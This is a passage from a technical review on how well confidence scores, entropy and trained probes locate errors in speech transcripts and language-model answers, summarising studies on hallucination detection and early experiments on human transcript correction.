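| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
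| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The confidence scores help locate errors. In Amazon's transcripts, 52% of the words marked on the basis of confidence were wrong, compared with at most about 8% of all words. The remaining marks were false alarms, and about half the errors had no mark. Kuhn and colleagues describe the AUCs as comparable to those in an earlier study of the older type of recogniser.

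Error detection would be worse in real use, because finding the best threshold for a transcript requires knowing which words are wrong. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70, but its standard deviation across transcripts was 0.22, so a fixed threshold of 0.70 would often be far from the best one. IBM's best threshold varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The recordings were also of fairly good quality and came from a single dataset.

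The figures leave out 7,489 deleted words, which have no score. The average WER was 11% and the recordings averaged 466 words, which implies roughly 41,000 errors, a little under a fifth of them deletions. Counting every deletion as a miss would lower the average recall from 52% to about 43%.

### Why scores track transcripts better than words

Confidence was a better guide to the quality of whole transcripts than to the correctness of individual words. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, the rank correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its WER ranged from −0.42 to −0.88, depending on the recogniser. The correlation between a word's confidence and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, since the word-level correlation tends to be low when errors are rare, but there are good reasons to expect a real difference.

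Averaging is one reason confidence scores rank whole transcripts more reliably than single words. Suppose correct words score 0.95 on average and wrong words 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen wrong word scores below a randomly chosen correct word about 83% of the time, which is an AUC similar to Whisper's. Suppose also that two transcripts have 466 words each, one with 5% of its words wrong and the other with 15%. Their expected average scores are 0.94 and 0.92. That gap is small, but an average of 466 scores varies much less by chance than a single score does, so the better transcript has the higher average about 98% of the time.

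The other reason is that noise, distance from the microphone or an unfamiliar accent affects a whole recording, lowering the scores of correct and incorrect words together. A low average is therefore a good sign of a bad recording, but it doesn't show which words are wrong. Soniox accordingly recommends treating a long stretch of low scores as a warning about the audio. Confidence scores can help a reviewer with a hundred transcripts decide which to check first, even if they are a poor guide to the errors within each transcript.

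### Confidence models trained on errors

Separate confidence models learn from examples of right and wrong words. In the simplest form, the model multiplies a list of features *h* for each token by learned weights and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training minimises

$$-\big[z_i \log c_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-c_i)\big]$$

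where *z* is 1 if the token is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike the recogniser's own training, this directly penalises a high score on a wrong word. The features may be token probabilities, the ranks of tokens in the beam search, or the network's internal activations.

Aggarwal and colleagues turned a copy of Whisper into such a model. They replaced its last layer, which normally scores the whole vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. Given the audio and a finished transcript, the copy scores each word. They trained it on English recordings from volunteers and tested it on those and on eight other datasets. For comparison, they trained an earlier type of add-on network that uses features from the recogniser. The table gives AUCs on six of the nine datasets.

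| Recordings | Token probability | Add-on network | Fine-tuned Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (same source as training) | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| Clean audiobooks | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.922 |
| Dinner parties | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.898 |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
| French audiobooks | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.863 |

The add-on network ranked words less accurately than plain token probabilities did on five of the eight unfamiliar datasets. The fine-tuned Whisper-large beat both on all nine datasets, including three in languages that its confidence training did not cover. On clean audiobooks, where errors were rare, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 0.204 to 0.643. It also improved on the built-in confidence scores of another company's recogniser, with an AUC of 0.938 against 0.862.

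Part of this success may come from using a large model to process the audio a second time, which also takes much more computation than reading off probabilities. A version built from Whisper's smallest model did not always beat plain probabilities. On Italian audiobooks, its AUC was 0.682, compared with 0.728 for plain probabilities.

Other estimators depend heavily on training data that matches their use. The add-on network by Jia and Van hamme has only about 400 parameters for word scores. After training on audiobooks, it reached an AUC of 0.778 on volunteers' recordings, slightly below the 0.792 of raw probabilities. Retraining it on 20,000 of the volunteers' utterances raised the AUC to 0.891. On dinner-party conversation, training on matching recordings barely changed the ranking (0.829 against 0.828) but made the scores much better calibrated.

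*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares trained detectors with an entropy score at the same false-alarm rate. The detectors use the internal activations of Parakeet, a speech recogniser from Nvidia. One is for errors caused by degraded audio, and another is for errors on clean audio, such as those caused by unfamiliar terms and accents.

| Recordings | Correct words flagged | Errors caught by entropy | Errors caught by trained detectors |
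|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls | 4.0% | 23.7% | 58.0% |
| Accented English | 1.1% | 13.3% | 39.4% |
| Financial calls with added distortion | 9.6% | 41.6% | 52.3% |
| Podcasts and online video (unseen) | 5.4% | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| Read newspaper text (unseen) | 0.7% | 7.4% | 29.7% |

On clean recordings from the sources used in training, the detectors caught two to three times as many errors as entropy did. On unseen podcasts and videos, the gain was less than four percentage points. Recall rose from 53% to 71% on one unseen set of spoken requests and fell from 75% to 44% on another. The best result in the table still left about four in ten errors unmarked.

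Speech language models, which combine an audio encoder with a large language model, show a similar pattern. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) uses attention weights to look for utterances in which Qwen-2-Audio or Voxtral-3B invented content. These weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. In a correct transcription, some of the attention moves along the recording as the text advances, but when the model hallucinates, it may stay on the opening moments.

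For detecting hallucinations in transcripts of parliamentary speech, average token entropy had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.49 for Qwen and 0.44 for Voxtral. Classifiers trained on attention weights scored 0.58 and 0.69, but this gain did not reliably carry over to telephone calls. On the calls, Qwen's classifiers flagged 67–79% of utterances, although only 21% contained hallucinations, and they ranked the utterances less well than perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal. For Voxtral, the better classifiers still slightly outperformed entropy.

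When the same two models translated speech, entropy's score fell to 0.25 for Qwen and 0.17 for Voxtral. Malinin and Gales had also found uncertainty a weaker guide to translations than to transcripts. But the scores for the two tasks here are not strictly comparable, because Waldendorf and colleagues labelled translations differently, counting the 5% with the lowest automatic quality scores as hallucinations. Classifiers trained on transcription were even worse at finding bad translations, with scores of 0.15 and 0.08. Training on translation instead raised both scores to 0.44.

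### Words the recogniser leaves out

End-to-end models lack the empty word that a confusion network could score. To recover some of that information, Peng and colleagues trained a deletion detector on the output of Parakeet's audio encoder, which has one set of activations for every 80 milliseconds. The detector flags moments that seem to contain speech but for which the recogniser produced no token. An interface could mark such a moment as a gap between two words.

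The detector was trained and tested on distorted recordings. A word counted as deleted if the recogniser transcribed it from the clean version but not from the distorted one. The detector found 45% of deleted words on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. It did best when parts of the audio were missing, finding 63%, but found only 21% when the distortion was reverberation. On unseen podcasts and videos, it found 23%.

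These rates would produce many false alarms in ordinary transcripts. In the evaluation by Kuhn and colleagues, about 19 of every 1,000 word pairs were deletions. A detector with the average rates above would find 8 or 9 of the 19 and raise about 46 false alarms.

In a live conversation, a system can ask the speaker about doubtful passages instead of sending them to a reviewer. Peng and colleagues had a language model ask these questions using the flags from all their detectors. On noisy financial speech, up to three rounds of questions reduced the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1%. However, they simulated the speaker's replies with another language model and a synthetic voice.

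### Text invented over silence and noise

Recognisers can also write text where nobody spoke. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gave Whisper large-v3 recordings without speech, so any text it produced was an error. It wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of room tone, 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds and 97% of 600 clips of music. The rate depends on the recordings and the settings, and Zolkepli switched off Whisper's procedure for retrying doubtful output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs.

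The problem also occurs in recordings of speech, but less often. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues transcribed more than 13,000 clips with Whisper and found whole invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Of these, 38% included harmful content, such as invented violence. Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia.

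Zolkepli attributes this to the decoder's similarity to a language model. When the audio provides little evidence, the decoder produces text that was common in training, such as "thank you for watching". It has no token for silence, so it can only represent silence by generating no more text. Because the invented phrase was common in training, its tokens can have high probabilities even though no sound supports them.

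Researchers can use human labels to test whether the scores reveal such passages. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators listened to 3,611 segments of company earnings calls and marked words in seven recognisers' transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. The recognisers disagreed on these segments, so the hallucination rates of 21–44% are far above normal. Most of the hallucinations were short and ordinary. On average, each system's ten most frequent phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and "you", "okay" and "thank you" appeared for all seven. Perplexity under a separate language model, GPT-2, was a weak signal, with an AUC of at most 0.62, because the invented text was as fluent as the rest.

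Whisper has three built-in warning signs. A low average log-probability suggests a doubtful transcript, a high compression ratio indicates repetitive text, and a separate probability estimates whether there was any speech. If the output looks unreliable, Whisper transcribes the segment again with more randomness. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on all three signs, and it got an F1 of 23.6% on the annotated calls. Flagging every segment would have scored higher at the hallucination rates in that dataset.

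This looks worse than the result for speech language models, where entropy alone reached an F1 of 0.50 for Qwen on parliamentary speech. The definitions differ, though. Waldendorf and colleagues used automatic labels that picked out large departures from the reference, while the human annotators also marked a single invented "you".

Whisper's internal activations contain more information than its output probabilities. A probe that Jasiński and colleagues trained on the sequence of decoder activations reached an F1 of 62.1% on held-out calls, with 58% precision and 67% recall. The probe classifies whole segments, so a reviewer would still have to find the invented words. About 12% of hallucinations went undetected by both this probe and two detectors that also used the reference transcript, and nearly all of those were single short words such as "was" or "the". Barański and colleagues found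 that a simpler probe trained on the calls reached an F1 of 77.3% on speech mixed with artificial non-speech sounds.

Most practical checks do not use the recogniser's probabilities. In voice-activity detection, a separate program finds the stretches with speech and sends only those to the recogniser. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examines a setting in some versions of Whisper that skips long silences. Other software deletes known hallucinated phrases after transcription. Zolkepli writes that such measures help, but that vLLM, a popular program for running models, does not offer Whisper's thresholds for log-probability, compression and silence.

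Phrase lists can flag correct transcriptions, because people do say "thank you". When Jasiński and colleagues flagged every segment containing a phrase from such a list, the AUC was 53.8%, barely better than guessing. When they flagged the phrase only if it was missing from the reference transcript, which a reviewer would not have, the AUC rose to 77.6%.

Developers can also change the recogniser itself. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the audio encoder's activations as Whisper large-v3 ran. This reduced the model's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

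Making a recogniser less likely to invent words can also make it miss real ones. In Zolkepli's tests, a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds. But it transcribed only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the standard large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. This may be worse for a reviewer, because an invented word at least appears in the transcript, where someone replaying the audio can notice it.

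Zolkepli reduced this conflict by training on both recordings without speech and synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without voices.

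## Tests of token signals against known errors in language model text

Open-ended answers have no reference transcript to compare them with, so researchers first have to decide which parts of an answer are false.

### Labelling the errors

Errors are easy to identify in short answers to trivia questions. A program searches the response for an accepted answer and counts the response as wrong if it finds none. Long answers mix true and false statements, so someone has to mark where each false one begins and ends.

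In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked several language models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates, places and citations, and searched the web for evidence on each. It labelled an entity as hallucinated if it did not find adequate support.

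Each entity gets the score of its most suspicious token. If a model writes a surname as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.99, a test of token probability uses 0.3. The study reports the AUC over all entities and the share of hallucinated entities flagged at the threshold that flags 10% of supported entities.

Labels made this way contain errors. A person who independently searched the web agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 (80.6%) but also rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

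Error rates like these can badly distort a test. Suppose 20 of 100 entities in an answer are false. Claude would mark about 16 of them as false, along with 13 of the 80 true ones, so nearly half of the entities it marked would be true. Against these labels, a detector that ranked every false entity above every true one would get an AUC of only about 0.75. A different share of false entities could raise that AUC, but to no more than about 0.82.

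The best detectors in the study scored 0.90. Claude's labels may be more accurate on ordinary answers than on planted errors. Alternatively, the detectors may have learned some of Claude's mistakes, because they were trained on its labels. Token probabilities involve no such training, so noisy labels probably make them look worse than they are, while the trained detectors may look better than they are.

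### Names, dates and citations

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of hallucinated entities caught when 10% of supported entities are flagged. The study reports token perplexity, which is 1 divided by the token's probability, so ranking tokens from highest to lowest perplexity is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest probability.

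| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) |
| Token entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

Token probabilities are a weak guide to errors in long answers. If 20 of 100 names and dates were false, a reviewer who checked the 14 flagged by entropy would find 6 of the errors and miss the other 14. With the best probe, the reviewer would check 22 or 23 and find 14 or 15 errors.

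Recognisers' confidence scores do better than this on transcripts, with an average AUC of 0.80 across the nine systems that Kuhn and colleagues tested. In the distorted financial calls that Peng and colleagues used, entropy caught 42% of wrong words at about the same false-alarm rate. For short trivia answers, token signals are about as good as they are for transcripts. This pattern is expected if freedom of wording and content weakens the signal, although short answers are also easier to label correctly.

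Model size may matter too. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on trivia and caught 86% of the errors, slightly better than the linear probe. On both kinds of long answer, token entropy also worked slightly better in the 8B model than in the 70B model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the errors that remain in a more accurate model may be harder to detect.

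A linear probe has the same form as the simplest confidence models for speech. It estimates the probability that each token is part of a hallucination, using the language model's activations for that token at a layer about 95% of the way through. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can score text as the model writes it. The stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the weights of the earlier layers. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the training includes a penalty for such changes.

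Training a probe on whole entities causes a problem, because the error may be in one token. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits might be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)\;+\;\omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the same penalty used to train confidence models for speech. *p* is the probe's output for a token, and *y* is 1 for a hallucination. The first sum runs over all tokens, and the weight *w* makes a token inside an entity count ten times as much as one outside. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe first learns roughly where hallucinations are, then learns to give a high score to at least one token in a false entity and low scores to every token in a true one.

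Entity labels leave out many errors. If an answer credits a real director with another director's film, both names are real but the connection between them is false. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the study wasn't designed to measure these errors or errors of reasoning.

### Where the mark falls

Scoring an entity by its most suspicious token does not show which token that is. Snel and Oh (2025) studied this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, with labels on the passages that the documents do not support. They recomputed the token probabilities for text by Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 chat models, all from 2023. Each model's text contained 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

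Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from correct tokens with an AUC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5. Once the model has written the first invented word, it generates the rest with little uncertainty, which fits Chakrabarti's finding that entropy halves within one token of an unsupported claim.

A highlight based on entropy tends to mark the start of an error and leave the rest unmarked. Suppose a summary says that a minister resigned "after a short illness in March", and the source mentions no illness. The highlight would most likely fall on "after", where the invention begins. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with that word and move on. Software could extend the highlight to the end of the phrase, but the probabilities give little indication of where the false passage ends. Averaging entropy over the passage would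 dilute the one informative token with five to seven uninformative ones.

The figure of 0.8 comes from pooling all responses. Snel and Oh found that, within single responses, the first token was sometimes easy to detect and sometimes not. The models are also several generations old.

Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, and located the token where each one states the answer. Entropy was highest at that token in only 20% of the responses, and within one token of it in 32%. In the other 68%, a reviewer who checked the most uncertain token would be at least two tokens away from the answer.

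### Errors that a threshold misses

A threshold cannot flag an error that the model gave a high probability, which is likely when the falsehood is common in training text. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted high-probability errors in answers to 22,267 factual questions. They tested five open-weight models after pretraining alone and again after further training to follow instructions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, or exp(average log-probability).

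From their counts, we can work out what would happen if an interface flagged every answer below 0.95.

| Instruction-trained model | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 55% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 39% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 30% | 78% |

Such a threshold would catch most errors, but it would also flag 30–55% of the correct answers. Precision looks good because the models got more than half of these hard questions wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong, and the Llama flag still caught the same shares of wrong and correct answers, its precision would be about 9%.

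These shares are approximate. The paper gives 1,768 confident errors for Qwen3-8B in one table and 924 in another, and its counts for Mistral-7B are also inconsistent. The labels seem reliable, since two annotators confirmed that 493 of 500 sampled confident errors were real mistakes.

Averaging can hide a doubtful token in an answer, as it can within a word. A three-token answer reaches an average of 0.95 if the first token has a probability of 0.86 and the other two have 1. Flagging answers by their least probable token might therefore miss a smaller share of errors but raise more false alarms.

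A threshold of 0.95 misses less than 1% of the pretrained models' errors. Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after later training, and Huang and colleagues conclude that this training is a main cause of them. But the same threshold also flags 75–89% of the pretrained models' correct answers, so it is far stricter for them than for the models with later training. Later training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers, and this shift accounts for part of the increase in confident errors. A different threshold could correct for the shift, but it could not restore any lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

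Confident wrong answers and confident correct answers both became more common during the training of one model, Tülu 3. After pretraining, 63 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.95. Imitating good answers raised this to 258, learning from preferences between pairs of answers to 621, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to 852. Confident correct answers rose from 6.5% of all questions to 24.6%. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%, so treating 0.95 as safe is about three times as risky with the final model as with the pretrained one.

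### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some of these high-probability errors occur on questions that the model can answer. To find such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first kept only questions that a model got right in all six attempts. They then put the same questions in a different setting, for example after a child's message asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

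For each model, they found the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. In the pretrained Mistral-7B, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

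Many of the confident errors recurred across settings. For the instruction-trained Mistral on trivia questions, the confident errors in two settings overlapped by 36%, against 8% for randomly chosen errors. The overlap shows that such errors are systematic, but it does not measure what share of all errors a threshold would miss, because the researchers excluded questions the model couldn't answer and chose settings likely to cause mistakes.

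Yeom and colleagues used a different definition of knowledge, counting a model as knowing an answer if the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer added up to at least 0.2. The total reached this threshold in 16% of errors by the smallest instruction-trained models and 47% of errors by Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models made fewer errors, but the correct answer had substantial probability in a larger share of them.

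A high threshold catches these errors. If the correct answer has a total probability of 0.2, a wrong first token can have at most 0.8. Wrong first tokens of this kind averaged 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest, so a threshold of 0.7 would catch the typical case.

In about 80% of these failures, the first token was consistent with the correct answer and the model went wrong later, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In the largest models, entropy at the second token was close to zero when the answer remained correct and much higher when it did not, so marking the second token would show the reader where the error is.

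When a model was nearly certain of a wrong answer, by contrast, the correct answer was often not among its top few choices. Huang and colleagues ranked all possible next tokens by probability and found where the correct answer's first token fell. For obscure facts, its median rank was 42nd in Mistral-7B and 16th in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. For better-known facts, it was 6th and 5th. Showing a reviewer the second-ranked token would therefore seldom reveal the right answer.

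### Popular wrong answers

Some confident errors name something better known than the correct answer. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it. About 40–70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. They also measured how strongly an answer was connected to the subject of the question by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both. By this measure, 20–40% of the wrong answers were more strongly connected to the subject than the correct ones.

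The wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave the average error unmarked. On questions about films and songs, confidence was generally higher for wrong answers that often appeared alongside the subject. For example, a model may name a film's producer as its director. A reviewer could easily make the same association, and the interface would then leave unmarked the errors that a person is likely to overlook. This is a conjecture, because nobody in the study reviewed the answers.

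A model can also report high confidence in wrong answers when asked how sure it is. In Okutomi (2026), *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions and said how likely it was to be right. It got 36.1% wrong, and in more than half of those cases it reported a confidence of at least 0.8. When the instructions allowed it to decline, confident errors fell from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions. The questions were the author's own, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

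Estimates of the share of errors that a probability threshold misses range from 5% to about 75%, mostly because the thresholds differ. In the models studied by Huang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.95 missed few errors but flagged up to 55% of correct answers. At a threshold that flagged only 10% of correct answers, token probability in Llama-3.3-70B missed half the errors in trivia answers and 70–76% of those in long answers. The Llama figures are closer to how usable highlighting would perform for a reviewer with limited time.

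### Scoring whole claims

Software could score claims instead of tokens, which may be too small to be true or false. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. In the paper's illustration, token scores assign some uncertainty to "physicist", which is correct but less predictable than the words around it. A score for the whole sentence combines the wrong year with the correct facts. SpanUQ divides the sentence into "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901" and assigns high uncertainty only to the year.

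SpanUQ is a probe with about 25 million parameters. It uses the activations of three middle layers to find where each claim starts and ends and to estimate how uncertain the claim is. Claims can overlap, because one phrase may be part of two of them.

The training labels come from repeated sampling. The model writes one main answer and 20 alternatives, and a second language model divides the main answer into claims and compares each claim with every alternative. The label is the share of contradictions among the alternatives that take a position:

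$$u = \frac{n_{\text{contradict}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{contradict}}}$$

If 12 alternatives support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 do not mention it, the label is 0.25. The probe learns to predict this number from a single answer, so users do not have to generate the 20 alternatives.

For Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ predicted which claims had a label of at least 0.5 with an AUC of 0.939. Token entropy averaged over each claim reached only 0.603, well below the 0.71 in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging may explain part of that gap, because entropy falls quickly after the first token of an error, but the models and labels also differ.

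A high score on this test means only that SpanUQ predicts disagreement between samples. If the model repeats a falsehood in every sample, the label is 0. Zhang and colleagues also had people check 2,000 claims, and they judged 18.6% of them false. We can use these results to compare what a reviewer would find by checking the most suspicious fifth of 1,000 such claims.

| Method | Claims checked | Errors found (of 186) | Recall | Precision |
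|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 200 | 102 | 55% | 51% |
| Token entropy | 200 | 64 | 35% | 32% |
| Random choice | 200 | 37 | 20% | 19% |

Token entropy finds almost twice as many errors as checking at random, and SpanUQ finds nearly three times as many. SpanUQ's recall and precision are close to the averages of 52% and 50% that Kuhn and colleagues found for speech recognisers. The comparison is rough, because false claims were more common here than wrong words were in the transcripts, which makes high precision easier, and because the recognisers were scored using the best threshold for each transcript. Still, matching the results of ordinary confidence scores on transcripts required a specially trained probe, and averaged token entropy did much worse.

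Comparing samples misses falsehoods that the samples repeat. People judged 5.8% of the claims that the samples contradicted least to be false. Among claims with high labels, 22.3% were true. A reviewer would have to check those true claims unnecessarily, though the samples did disagree on most of them.

### Mathematical reasoning

A reasoning error may not involve a false name or date that can be marked. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, although they had trained the probes only on entities. They scored each solution by its most suspicious token and checked whether wrong solutions scored higher than correct ones.

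| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 (16%) | 0.78 (43%) |
| Token entropy | 0.78 (45%) | 0.69 (32%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 (58%) | 0.79 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.85 (57%) | 0.86 (69%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.88 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

As before, the percentages are the share of wrong solutions caught when 10% of correct ones are flagged. Entropy did better than the other token signal in the small model but worse in the large one, so a designer would need to test the particular model to choose between them. Probes did well on a kind of error they were not trained on, which suggests that they respond to something more general than invented names.

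The test shows whether a solution contains an error, but not where. A longer solution has more tokens, so it has more chances to produce one very suspicious score. If models write longer solutions to problems they get wrong, some of the separation between correct and incorrect solutions may come from length alone.

Someone checking a proof or calculation needs to know which step failed, but the most uncertain token may mark a choice between two valid methods. The same problem occurs in code, as in the suggestion where the highlight fell on a harmless function name and missed the wrong sign. An AUC for whole solutions is therefore weak evidence of how well highlights inside them would work.

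### Better estimators or better thresholds

Despite these results, the network may still encode that an answer is doubtful, and token probability may just be a poor measure of it. If so, changing the threshold would be the wrong remedy, because it can only reduce missed errors by adding false alarms, or the reverse, whereas a better estimator could reduce both.

The probe results strongly support this reply. When each method flagged 10% of correct entities, a probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities in long answers, while token probability caught 30%. The probes' advantage was just as large on medical questions, which were not in their training data, whereas trained error detectors for speech often lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar recordings. But the medical labels also came from Claude, so some of the probes' apparent skill could still be agreement with Claude's habits.

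Huang and colleagues compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two models, all given with a confidence of at least 0.95. Even within this range, the confidence level somewhat distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for the Qwen model. Entropy at the final layer was slightly better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

Sampling ten answers and checking whether they agreed was nearly useless, scoring 0.54 and 0.52, because the models mostly repeated their mistakes. A linear probe on the activations of another version of Mistral-7B scored 0.80 on a larger set of confident answers. This was the best of the signals, but it still failed to distinguish many errors from correct answers.

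There is also evidence that networks hold information that their output does not show. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. In a substantial share of the cases where a model failed to give the correct answer, they could still decode that answer's first token from the middle layers, where it ranked above the first tokens of other answers of the same type.

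This test requires knowing the correct answer, so it cannot be used to flag errors. Finding the right first token also does not ensure a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the correct first token at the last step, most of the models chose it in a majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

Outside information can also improve an estimate. Ni and colleagues combined token probabilities with their counts of how popular an answer is and how often it appears with the subject of the question. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. But a separate measure of how well confidence matched correctness on each question rose only from 77.1% to 83.7%. Most of the gain was apparently in calibration, which would help more with setting a threshold than with finding errors.

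Developers could instead try to stop later training from producing confident errors. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training can push the preferred answer above the rejected one. After eight rounds of this training, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it. It had made about 1,600 at the start, so the limit mainly prevented an increase.

The best probe misses more than a quarter of hallucinated entities in long answers while flagging a tenth of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop a model mid-answer if any token seemed too likely to be hallucinated. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they judge the method impractical for that purpose. Highlighting suspect tokens does less harm than refusing to answer, since the reader can still see the answer and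 check it.

Probes are also harder for outsiders to use. Some commercial interfaces provide token probabilities, but a probe needs the model's activations, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models. It may be possible to run a closed model's text through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues applied probes to text written by other models, AUC usually fell by only 0.02–0.04. All five models in that comparison were open and had at most 70 billion parameters. The probes did worse on text from the larger models, perhaps because smaller models have not learned some of the facts that larger ones have. If so, the method would work least well on text from the most capable models.

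## Experiments with people correcting transcripts

Since 2001, researchers have tested whether people correct speech transcripts faster or more accurately when software marks the doubtful words. In most experiments, the marks improved neither speed nor accuracy.

### Early studies of dictation and voicemail

For *Multimodal Error Correction for Speech User Interfaces* (2001), Suhm, Myers and Waibel built a dictation system that let people correct a word by repeating it, spelling it aloud, writing it with a pen or choosing from a list. One version also highlighted words that were likely to be wrong. The 15 participants corrected an average of 4.1 words per minute with highlights and 4.8 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a keyboard and mouse, they corrected 6.6.

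Suhm and colleagues blamed the confidence scores, which classified 89% of words correctly as right or wrong. Software that marked nothing would have classified about 75% correctly, because the recogniser got about 75% of words right. The experiment also measured finding and fixing errors together. One way of fixing an error, repeating the word, worked only 35% of the time, so participants often had to try again. Vertanen (2009) argues in *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition* that fixing errors can take so long that it hides any time saved in finding them.

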